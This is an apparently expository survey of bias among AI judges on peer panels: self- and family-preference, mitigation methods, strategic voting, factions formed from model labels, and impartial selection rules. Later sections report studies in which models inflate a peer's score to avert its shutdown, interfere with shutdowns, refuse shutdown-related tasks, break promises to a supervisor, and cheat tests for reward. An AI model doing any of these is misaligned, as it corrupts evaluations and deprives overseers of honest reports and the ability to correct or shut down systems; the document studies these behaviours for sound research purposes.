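Awuni and colleagues looked only at how judges treat their relatives, while Yang and colleagues looked at how each model judges its own answers. Some of the rivals in the second study were relatives of the judge, as with two sizes of Gemma 3. A judge that favours its relatives will choose itself less often against them, which lowers its measured self-preference. A family can therefore show a positive family preference in the first study and little or no self-preference in the second. Yang and colleagues acknowledge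 that they did not fully separate the two effects.

Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they scored each answer or checked it against a list of requirements. They suggest that judges can identify their own answers more easily in a direct comparison. The difference in format may be one reason why Yang and colleagues, who used direct comparisons, found larger effects than Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who used separate scores.

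A model can favour itself on one task and not on another. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 1.34 in programming but 0.71 on a set of medical conversations, where it judged its own answers more strictly than those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78 in programming and 0.93 on the medical set. Judges favoured themselves more on communication and emergency referrals than on medical accuracy.

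Pombal and colleagues had no answer key for the medical set, so they used the majority verdict of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, as the reference. They note that this understates self-preference, because a judge's bias also influences the reference. Even so, self-preference changed some models' total scores by up to ten points out of 100.

The evidence for family preference is also mixed. Awuni and colleagues found it in all four families they tested, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues found it in only two of four. Llama judges showed it in the first study but not in the second. The newest judges in any of these studies date from 2025, so to know how biased a current panel is, an organiser would have to test its members on the task in question.

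### Recognition, agreement and familiarity

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to favour them. Fine-tuning could strengthen both the recognition and the preference. The researchers proposed that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it.

Later work has weakened this evidence. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models.

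Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found more support for the idea in a test of reading comprehension. When the judge's answer was wrong and its rival's was right, judges were much more likely to choose the wrong answer if they also identified it as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. However, a model may guess which answer it wrote by picking the one it agrees with. It would then identify and prefer the same answer even without recognising its own writing.

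Another of their experiments suggests that this happens. The judge first rewrote its rival's answer in its own words, so that the two answers no longer differed in style. Both self-recognition and self-preference then increased, although self-preference should have fallen if judges relied only on style. Once the styles matched, the judges apparently chose the answer whose content they agreed with.

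Style still matters, at least for strong models. Mahbub and Feng also paired the rival's correct answer with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong answer with an explanation written by the rival. The three strongest judges then chose the correct answer more often.

Judges can also favour text they do not recognise. In research on preference leakage, judges favoured models trained on the judges' own answers, even though they could hardly identify those models' work. Familiarity could explain this. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and it may give better marks to text with more probable tokens.

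Awuni and colleagues measured the log-probability that each judge assigned to answers. The average per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others. These figures correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%, so text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it.

Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but the effect remained statistically significant. Belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds by about 35% before the adjustment and 12% after it.

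This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Shared training could make relatives' answers both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge, without one causing the other. In this kind of model, adding a variable can also change a coefficient for technical reasons. Awuni and colleagues suggest a stronger test that would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

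### Attempts to reduce the bias

#### Hiding the author

Removing names is not enough to stop judges favouring their own answers, because they can still respond to style. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, which made judges somewhat better at rejecting their own wrong answers. The rate of choosing the correct rival answer rose from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral-Small and from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi-K2. Human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers.

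Accuracy over all cases, including those where the judge's own answer was right, rose for six of nine models and fell for three, with a drop of 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. The method is also awkward for a panel whose members judge one another, because it alters only the judge's own answer and so every judge needs a different version of the material.

Having an outside model rewrite all the answers avoids this problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 put both answers into the same lively style and found little change in meaning. This reduced the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But rewriting the style cannot help if a judge prefers an answer because it agrees with the content.

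#### Changing how the judge decides

Asking a judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. After controlling for poor judgment, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen models became more biased. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference on the instruction-following test.

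Yang and colleagues had more success by splitting up the decision. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these five choices decided the winner. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average across four strongly biased models, but much of this came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, where it fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three was less than 20%.

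#### Steering internal activations

An organiser with access to a model's internal workings can also intervene in them. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B as it compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, during biased and unbiased verdicts. They used the difference between the two sets to make a steering vector, which they added to the activations during later verdicts. They built other vectors by optimisation.

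The best steering vectors reversed 97% of the choices in which the model had wrongly preferred itself. Fine-tuning reversed 49%, and a prompt warning the model about the bias reversed none. But the same vectors reversed 47% to 93% of the choices in which the model had rightly preferred itself, compared with 11% for fine-tuning. A vector that made the model vote against itself would produce similar results, so the 97% doesn't show that steering made the model a fairer judge.

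#### Correcting the scores

An organiser can adjust a judge's scores instead of changing the judge. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's self-bias and family bias on a sample that humans have also rated, then subtracting them from its later scores. This works only if the new answers are similar to those in the sample, because the bias varies by task.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that needs no human ratings. A small neural network compares the two candidate answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It then adjusts how much the verdict changes the candidates' ratings. The network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

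Before the correction, judges rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the others rated them. Afterwards, the range was from 15% lower to 4% higher. We would expect a method trained to increase agreement to narrow this range, so the comparison with humans is more informative. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the method can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. If most of a panel comes from one family, the average will include that family's preference, and the correction will pull the remaining judges towards it.

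A correction, like a prediction, must not depend on the candidates' current reports, or the rule is no longer impartial. The organiser can ensure this by setting the correction in advance, using separate data, and applying it to each judge's report individually.

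## Whether AI judges vote strategically or by loyalty

Impartial rules are meant for agents that misreport to improve their own chances. To do this, a model must be able to work out which false report would help it, be disposed to submit that report instead of an honest one, and have an incentive to win, which could come from its instructions or its training. A judge may also misreport out of loyalty, to help another agent. Studies from 2026 examine these conditions one at a time, and none covers all of them.

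### Finding a profitable false vote

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that mainly tests capability. In each test, the model is one of five voters in an election with three to five alternatives. Its prompt contains the voting rule, the tie-breaking order, the other four ballots and a ranking that it should treat as its own preference.

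A program then tries every ballot the model could submit. With five alternatives, there are 120 possible rankings, or 32 possible ballots if voters can approve as many alternatives as they like. A false ballot benefits the model if the resulting winner is higher in its assigned ranking than the winner under a truthful ballot.

For example, suppose the alternatives are X, Y and Z, the one with the most first places wins, and ties go to the first in alphabetical order. Two voters put X first, two put Y first, and the fifth voter is a model whose assigned ranking is Z, Y, X. If the model votes truthfully, X and Y tie and X wins, which the model ranks last. If it puts Y first, Y wins by three votes to two. Two of the six possible rankings begin with Y, so a ballot filled in at random would get the model a better result than a truthful one a third of the time.

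The benchmark has 600 elections. A profitable false ballot exists in half of them, and the random success rates for those 300 depend on the rule:

| Voting rule | How it picks the winner | Random ballots that are profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 27% |
| Borda | Most points, with more points for higher places | 13% |
| Approval | Most approvals | 19% |
| Instant-runoff | Repeatedly drops the alternative with the fewest first places | 30% |
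| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins, with ties counting half | 22% |

The average is 22%, so a model would have to do clearly better than that to show any skill. How often language models succeed is unknown. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues planned to collect 9,600 responses from four models, but their paper reports only baselines such as these. They found no earlier study with comparable figures, and none appears to have come out by early December 2026. Current models that reason step by step can probably do the calculation, since it requires checking at most 120 ballots.

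How often manipulation succeeds by chance is also a poor guide to which voting rules are hard to manipulate. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The networks learned to exploit Borda fairly easily and had more trouble with instant-runoff, the reverse of the order in the table.

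The benchmark can also separate a model's ability to vote strategically from its disposition to do so, because each election comes with four prompts. One asks for a truthful vote, and one stresses that honest voting matters for collective decisions. The other two ask for the best achievable winner, either directly or by casting the model as an expert on voting. A model that finds ballots leading to a better winner when asked to, but votes truthfully after the reminder about honesty, is able to vote strategically but not disposed to.

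In 300 of the elections, models have nothing to gain from a false ballot, so these elections test whether they misreport anyway. The scoring for these elections is too strict because it counts any ballot that differs from the truthful one as a failed manipulation. Under plurality, a model would fail for reordering the lower places, which the rule ignores.

The model's preferences come from the prompt, and the model is never one of the alternatives, so even a perfect score would not show that a model tries to win when it is a candidate.

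### Honest rankings in matching markets

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested models whose reports did affect their own results. Five job seekers each ranked five companies, and a rule then matched each job seeker with one company. In other versions, the agents were students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran each setting 100 times.

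Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes a profitable lie easier to find. The prompts explained the rule but did not mention whether honesty was the best strategy. Hoshino and colleagues compared five rules, all of which earlier researchers had tried on people:

| Rule | How it works | Can a false ranking help? | Truthful rankings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Companies keep their best applicant so far and may still switch to a better one | No | 45–55% |
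| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | The same, but removes applications that block others and end in rejection anyway | Sometimes | 65–70% |
| Boston | Companies accept applicants for good, starting with those who ranked them first | Yes | Widespread misreporting |
| Random serial dictatorship | Job seekers choose in random order | No | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Job seekers trade their priority at one company for priority at another | No | 56–72% in one experiment, 87–96% in another |

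Under both forms of deferred acceptance, the models reported truthfully much more often than people had. Hoshino and colleagues had predicted the opposite for the efficiency-adjusted form, because a false ranking can benefit the participant who submits it under that form, and they expected models to be more strategic than people. The result does not show why the models were truthful. They may have been disposed to tell the truth, or they may have failed to notice when a false ranking would help them.

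The models also submitted false rankings under top trading cycles, where lying cannot help a job seeker, so strategy in the usual sense doesn't explain these reports. If everyone is truthful, this rule always produces an efficient match, meaning that no job seeker could do better without another doing worse. But in some of the job-market settings, fewer than half of the runs were efficient. In each inefficient run, at least one job seeker must have submitted a false ranking.

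Random serial dictatorship is as safe for honest agents as top trading cycles and much easier to understand, and at least 99% of its runs were efficient in every setting. The difference in results suggests that some models misjudged how top trading cycles works. GPT-5.2 also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have led to more mistakes or fewer clever lies.

This matters for impartial rules because they remove the benefit of lying but do not prevent it. A judge that misunderstands the rule may still mark down its rivals, believing this helps. An organiser could reduce this risk by choosing a simple rule and explaining to the models that their reports cannot affect their own chances. This approach is untested for peer judging, since the agents in this study reported their own preferences, not how good their rivals were.

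### Factions among models with visible labels

A model may also favour others without gaining anything. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. The groups played two games that did not reward agents for being chosen or for supporting their own family.

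In Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader in each round and may vote for itself. The group succeeds if one agent gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, every agent votes to remove another, and an agent with about two thirds of the votes has to leave. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest family within 20 rounds, or 30 for groups of 25. In both games, each agent also sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice in every round.

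The researchers varied what the agents were told about one another's model families. In some runs, the agents saw no family names. In others, they saw everyone's true family, including their own. In a third set, the researchers shuffled the names, so a Qwen model might read that it was a Gemma model surrounded by Nemotron and GPT-OSS models. Some groups had equal numbers from each family and others did not. Two games, three group sizes, two types of group composition and three kinds of labelling made 36 settings, and the researchers ran each one 50 times.

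To find factions, Del Giudice and colleagues recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote another agent had just sent it. They then used a program to sort the agents into clusters that tended to agree. They compared these clusters with the families on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means a perfect match. They also measured whether agents agreed more with peers with the same label. They counted a setting as factional only if both patterns were statistically significant.

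| Labels the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Overlap in Leader Election | Overlap in Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled families | Announced families | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Factions formed in all 24 settings with family labels, whether true or shuffled, and in none of the 12 settings without labels. When the labels were shuffled, the agents grouped by announced family rather than true family. The factions matched the true families significantly in only two of the 12 shuffled settings, both with nine agents in families of unequal size. With so few agents, giving everyone a false label forces all members of one true family to share the same false label, so the two groupings partly overlap.

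The reputation of a company or model cannot explain the factions, because the agents still formed them when the researchers replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral. In Exclusion games with nine agents and equal families, the overlap was 0.95 with shuffled colours and 0.69 with shuffled family names.

The agents also had little other information. Without a label, the models named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers. With a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and gave their true family in 11%. Their messages carried faint traces of family style, since models predicted text from their own family slightly better, but the factions did not follow this difference.

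Hiding labels is therefore an easy way to prevent this kind of faction, and Del Giudice and colleagues recommend it. The software that runs the group can still keep a record of which model is which. But hiding labels does not remove the family preference that comes from familiar text.

#### The cost to the group

Labels also made the groups slower and less successful. The table compares groups that saw true labels with groups that saw none. In the last two rows, the agents answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark and elected one agent, whose answer became the group's answer.

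| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% |

Across the first five rows, the average success rate fell from 96% to 81%. More than two fifths of this drop comes from Exclusion with 12 agents. The average leaves out Exclusion with 25 agents because it was too hard for a useful comparison. No labelled group succeeded at it, and only 8 of 100 unlabelled groups did. In the two games, labelled groups also needed about 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text on average.

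The science questions are the closest to real peer judging, because the group has to choose one member's answer and some answers are better than others. The loss of seven or eight percentage points includes wrong answers and groups that never agreed on a leader, so it does not measure how often agents passed over a better answer out of loyalty.

#### Loyalty or coordination

These results don't prove that the models were loyal in the sense of wanting their family to do well. The agents had to settle on the same candidate to reach agreement, and a shared label is an obvious way to do that. Agents in the mislabelled runs wrote about coalitions and voting blocs, and when agents in the 12-agent games saw true labels, 32% to 62% of messages named a family. But groups without labels agreed faster, so if the agents used labels only to coordinate, the labels worked poorly for that purpose.

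The prompts may also have given models a motive to become the leader or avoid removal. In them, the elected leader was the group's only channel to humans, and agents in Exclusion would win if few enough agents remained. The unlabelled groups received the same prompts and did better, so these motives alone cannot explain the difference, but they may have strengthened the factions.

The shuffled labels and the lower success rates are better evidence that visible labels change how models vote than the absence of factions without labels is. For unlabelled agents, the researchers checked only whether they grouped by true family, which the agents could hardly identify. The agents may have formed other alliances that this test would miss.

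The danger for a peer panel is that models support candidates with their own label even when the models themselves cannot win. An impartial rule does not prevent this. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only text-based games played by open-weight models of roughly 20 to 35 billion parameters, so larger or closed models may behave differently.

### Inflated scores for models facing shutdown

In the experiments so far, the models being judged could lose only a game. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an experiment in which a low score would lead to another model's shutdown. The judge had a record of its past work with that model but was not told to protect it.

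All eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, took some action to protect their peers. One such action was inflating an underperforming peer's score to keep it above the shutdown threshold. In other scenarios, models interfered with the shutdown itself. They protected even uncooperative peers, though less often than peers that had worked well with them.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike most of the other models, openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown and argued that the model deserved an appeal. An organiser can handle an open refusal more easily than a false score, because they can see the refusal and ask another judge.

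The prompt can strongly influence such experiments. As Kahn notes, Google DeepMind researchers found that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

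A later replication with five of the models also found that they protected their peers, and that they usually protected cooperative peers more. It had too few runs to confirm the size of the effect. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had since changed the model.

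The replication also tested whether AIs protect their peers out of loyalty to other AIs. The researchers kept the working history the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models they tested, protection of humans and of AIs did not differ significantly. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would fit this result better than a special bond between AI systems.

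The cause of this peer protection is still unclear. Song's team suggests several possibilities, including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm. In the replication, smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to protect peers more than larger ones. Giving models more time to reason increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

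The judge gained nothing for itself by inflating its peer's score, so an impartial rule would not prevent the inflation. If the two were competing for one place, protecting the peer would even hurt the judge's own chances.

How much harm the inflation does depends on how the organiser uses the scores. If a judge adds two points to every candidate's score, the ranking stays the same, but candidates that should fail a fixed pass mark may pass. If it adds more for candidates it has worked well with, the ranking can change as well. An organiser can make both problems less likely by leaving the consequences of a score and the judge's history with the candidates out of the judge's prompt.

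### How training could create an incentive

A model may have an incentive to win even if its prompt never mentions winning. Developers improve many models through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model's reward depends on its rank among its peers, this process could teach it to mark down its rivals.

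The three-model example from the beginning shows how. A wins if it gives B a score below 8 and loses if it gives B a 9. Suppose A's score for B varies a little from run to run, and A receives a reward only when it wins. Training then reinforces the runs in which A happened to give B a low score, and low scores become more common. A doesn't need to understand the voting rule or intend to cheat. All that matters is whether the following difference is above zero:

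P(A wins if it marks B down) − P(A wins if it scores B honestly).

Under an impartial rule, A's report can't change its own chance of being selected, whatever the others report, so the reward gives A no incentive to learn to slant its reports. Impartial rules can therefore also help developers avoid training dishonest judges, even if the judges don't understand the rule. This requires each model's reward to depend only on its own selection. If the developer rewards A whenever any of its relatives wins, A can again learn to slant its reports.

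No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether AI judges vote strategically or by loyalty. The closest evidence concerns reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure it, and the full paper is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

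The difficulty is that a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's intentions behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the developer prefers the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

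rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it − rate when the developer prefers it.

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain coding style, it might adopt that style because it assumed users liked it too. Using two opposing beliefs rules out this simpler explanation.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

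| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before learning either belief, the late version already broke its promise nearly as often as in the 87% case, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task.

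The pattern also appeared in harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 coding tests, later versions chose the grader's preference more often over those of users, developers and a fictional EU law. Their choices between those other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Højmark and colleagues do not know why.

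The researchers checked their method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The measure rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the version that cheated. In another model, which had learned cheating less thoroughly, it rose only from 2 to 15.

None of these tests involved judging rivals, and OpenAI did not release the o3 versions tested. Still, the results suggest how an incentive learned in training could affect a peer panel. A reward-seeking judge might mark down its rivals if it believes its grader rewards a high rank, even if the prompt asks only for fair scores, but it might score fairly if it believes its grader rewards accuracy.

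An impartial rule would help with such a judge only if the judge believed its report could not affect its reward. A judge that had merely learned the habit of giving rivals low scores would be harder to correct. Højmark and colleagues point out that models can learn narrow tricks that earn rewards without any general tendency to seek them. Such a habit might persist after the organiser switches to an impartial rule, because it does not depend on what the judge believes about the rule. To prevent the habit, the developer would need to use an impartial rule during training as well as in the final contest.

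The same method could test an actual judge. One copy of the judge would learn that graders reward a high rank for its own answers, while developers want accurate scores for rivals. The other copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy scored the same rival answers lower than the second did, its beliefs about reward would be influencing its judgments, since self-preference bias alone should affect both copies about equally.

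## Extending impartiality from a model to its lineage

Under an impartial rule, a model cannot raise its own chance of selection by biasing its report, whether the bias is strategic or reflects its taste.

Aziz and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not deal with every bias an agent may have. In *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018), Xu, Zhao and colleagues avoid calling their rule "impartial" because the word might suggest that the rule also removes unconscious bias.

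### What an impartial rule leaves in place

A model can still help its relatives. In the five-agent example, where B has three nominations and C has two, the permutation mechanism selects B 62% of the time and C 38% of the time. If C and D belong to the same lineage, D can help C by switching its vote from B to C. C then has three nominations and B has two, so C wins 62% of the time and B wins 38%. D's own chance of winning is zero in both cases.

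The same switch shows that a model can still harm a rival, since B's chance fell by as much as C's rose.

An impartial rule also does nothing about a vote total that is itself biased, for example by a taste that a large family shares.

Favouritism of this kind is common among people. Olckers and Walsh review studies in which village chiefs were more likely to give food subsidies to their relatives, and a loan committee favoured applicants with social ties to it. In a study of promotions, employees inflated the grades of coworkers who were not competing with them. Some of the same studies concluded that local judges were still the best option, so whether favouritism rules out peer judging depends on how large its effect is.

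### The family's share of the judges

A simple formula gives the size of the effect when the organiser averages the judges' support. Let s be the share of a candidate's judges that belong to its own family. The lift is the extra support those judges give it compared with the other judges. The candidate's average support is then

support from unrelated judges + s × lift.

Awuni and colleagues compared different judges of the same candidates and found that related judges scored a candidate 0.067 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with a panel of unrelated judges, a candidate therefore gains about 0.017 if a quarter of the judges are relatives and about 0.034 if half are.

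The gain varies by family. If its own family made up half the panel, a Gemma model would gain 0.042 and a Llama model 0.017, half of their respective lifts of 0.084 and 0.034.

In head-to-head comparisons, the gain lowers the other candidates' scores. If one of four families gains 0.034, the other three lose an average of about 0.011 each, so its lead over them grows by about 0.045.

These numbers are small, but so are the gaps on many leaderboards. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between adjacent models in the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark with an AI judge. Even the gain from a quarter of the panel, 1.7 points, is larger than that. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ.

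Awuni and colleagues also checked how often the choice of judges changed the winner of a comparison. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate disagreed with a balanced panel of four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism explains at most part of this disagreement, because any change of judges changes some verdicts. Used alone, their Gemma judge disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, mainly because it tended to choose whichever answer came first. They advise against letting a family with candidates dominate the panel.

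### Entering more copies

When the candidates are also the judges, a developer can increase its family's share by entering more models. Suppose a developer enters several versions of its model alongside nine unrelated models. Each version receives scores from the developer's other versions and from the nine unrelated models.

| Versions entered | Related judges per version | Share of judges | Gain in average support |
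|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 9 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.007 |
| 4 | 3 of 12 | 25% | 0.017 |
| 7 | 6 of 15 | 40% | 0.027 |
| 10 | 9 of 18 | 50% | 0.034 |

The table is based on the assumption that sister versions favour each other as much as models in the average family did in the study by Awuni and colleagues. Near-identical copies could favour each other more or less than this, since some models favour their own answers and others mark them down.

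Leaving out all scores within a family would reduce the family's share of its own members' judges to zero and remove this gain. But its members could still improve their position by marking down rivals from other families, just as a single model can when the organiser deletes only self-scores.

### Defining lineage impartiality

A stricter condition treats the lineage as the party with an interest in the result. Assume for now that every agent belongs to exactly one lineage. A rule is lineage-impartial if, for every agent i in lineage S,

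sum of f_j(G) over all j in S = sum of f_j(G′) over all j in S

whenever G and G′ differ only in i's outgoing arrows. In words, a judge's report cannot change the total chance of its lineage.

Neither condition implies the other. The permutation mechanism is impartial, but D's switch raised its lineage's total. Conversely, a lineage-impartial rule could let D shift some of C's chance to itself, because this would leave their total unchanged. An organiser will usually want both conditions.

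Protecting the rule against every possible coalition sacrifices almost all of its accuracy. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule that chooses k of n agents has a ratio of at most k/(n − 1) if no two agents can both gain by misreporting together. For one winner among twelve models, the limit is 1/11, while a pure lottery already achieves 1/12.

The proof for one winner starts with no votes cast. At least two agents, say 1 and 2, then each have a chance of at most 1/(n − 1) of being selected. Now suppose agents 1 and 2 nominate each other. The rule must not let both gain from this, so one of them, say agent 1, still has a chance of at most 1/(n − 1). If agent 1 then withdraws its vote, its chance stays the same because the rule is impartial. Agent 1 is now the only agent with a nomination, but the rule selects it with a chance of at most 1/(n − 1).

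Lineage impartiality is a weaker requirement, because it protects only against groups the organiser has identified in advance. Agents from different lineages can still trade favours.

### Why two lineages are not enough

Suppose all the candidates belong to two lineages, S and T, and the rule always picks one winner. Then

total chance of S + total chance of T = 1.

As with the two AIs that judge each other, a report that cannot change one lineage's total cannot change the other's. A judge's report cannot change its own lineage's total, so it cannot change either total. Changing one report at a time can turn any set of reports into any other, so the choice between S and T cannot depend on any report.

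The rule can only choose between the lineages by a fixed lottery. Reports can still determine which member of a lineage wins, so the organiser could toss a coin between S and T and let the lineage that loses the toss choose the winner from the other. But if every good model belongs to S, the winner still comes from T half the time.

Exact Dollar Partition has the same limit if each lineage forms one group. Suppose eight models from S and four from T compete for three places. Each model gives one point to the other lineage, so S receives four points and T receives eight, whatever the models report. S therefore always gets one place and T gets two, even if all of T's models are worse.

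The argument fails if the rule can select nobody, or if a candidate from outside both lineages can win. It also does not apply when all the candidates come from one lineage, as in some self-improvement pipelines, because that lineage's total chance of winning is then always 1.

### Three or more lineages

With a third lineage, there is always somebody who can choose between the other two. An organiser can treat each lineage as one agent:

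1. Ignore all reports that models make about their own lineage.
2. Combine each lineage's remaining reports into a single vote for another lineage, for example the one with the model it scores highest.
3. Use the permutation mechanism to choose the winning lineage.
4. Select the member of that lineage to whom the other lineages give the highest scores.

A model's report cannot change its lineage's chance in step 3, because the permutation mechanism is impartial. The report also cannot affect which member of the lineage wins in step 4. The procedure therefore satisfies both conditions.

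Suppose lineage S votes for T, while T and U vote for S. S wins in four of the six possible orders and T in the other two. If U switches its vote to T, the chances of S and T reverse, but U never wins in either case. If only S switches its vote, from T to U, it gains nothing because it still wins two thirds of the time.

In this example, the winner has 5/3 votes on average, or five sixths of the maximum. No impartial rule that always picks a winner can guarantee more with three agents that each cast one vote. However, the guarantee is now measured in votes cast by lineages, not models. If one lineage has eight models and two others have two each, the eight share a single vote, which loses much of the information in their individual judgments.

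Extra copies no longer give a lineage extra votes. They do give the other lineages more versions to choose from, which is harmless if one of those versions really is better. Under Exact Dollar Partition, with each lineage as one group, extra copies can even reduce a lineage's share. For example, a lineage with eight of twelve models can receive at most four of the twelve points. But Aziz and colleagues designed the rule for groups of nearly equal size, and a small lineage could earn more places than it has members.

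Treating a lineage as one agent also gives developers a reason to hide that their models are related. A developer whose models pass as two unrelated lineages gets two votes instead of one, and each lineage can vote for the other.

### Splitting judges by conflicts of interest

Xu and colleagues developed a peer-review method for scientific conferences, where a reviewer may have written several papers, often with co-authors. Their conflict graph links each reviewer to every paper in which they have an interest, as an author, supervisor or colleague. The method must prevent reviewers from changing the rank of any paper linked to them. Applied to AI, this is stricter than lineage impartiality, because it prevents a model from changing the rank of any relative, not only the lineage's total chance of selection.

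Their Divide-and-Rank method works as follows:

1. Find the connected parts of the conflict graph, so that no conflict links one part to another.
2. Combine these parts into two sides of roughly equal size.
3. Have the reviewers on each side review only papers from the other side.
4. Rank the papers on each side separately.
5. Merge the two rankings by giving each side a fixed set of positions.

The method also preserves broad agreement among reviewers. If every reviewer ranks the papers they saw from one set above all the others they saw, the final ranking places a paper from that set above a paper outside it whenever the two share a reviewer.

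The method needs a conflict graph that can be split into two suitable sides. Xu and colleagues tested this on the 489 papers submitted to ICLR 2017, treating all 1,417 authors as reviewers. The graph had 253 separate parts, the largest containing 133 papers. When they removed the 50 authors with the most papers from the reviewer pool, the largest part shrank to 18 papers. For ICLR 2018, splitting the reviewers reduced the average match between reviewers and papers by about 11%, roughly as much as a random split did.

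#### Fixed positions on a short leaderboard

The fixed positions in step 5 can disadvantage a small group of AI models. Suppose twelve models belong to three lineages of four, so that one side has eight models and the other has four. The method gives the larger side ranks 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12, and the smaller side ranks 2, 5, 8 and 11. Whatever the models report, none of the four on the smaller side can rank first.

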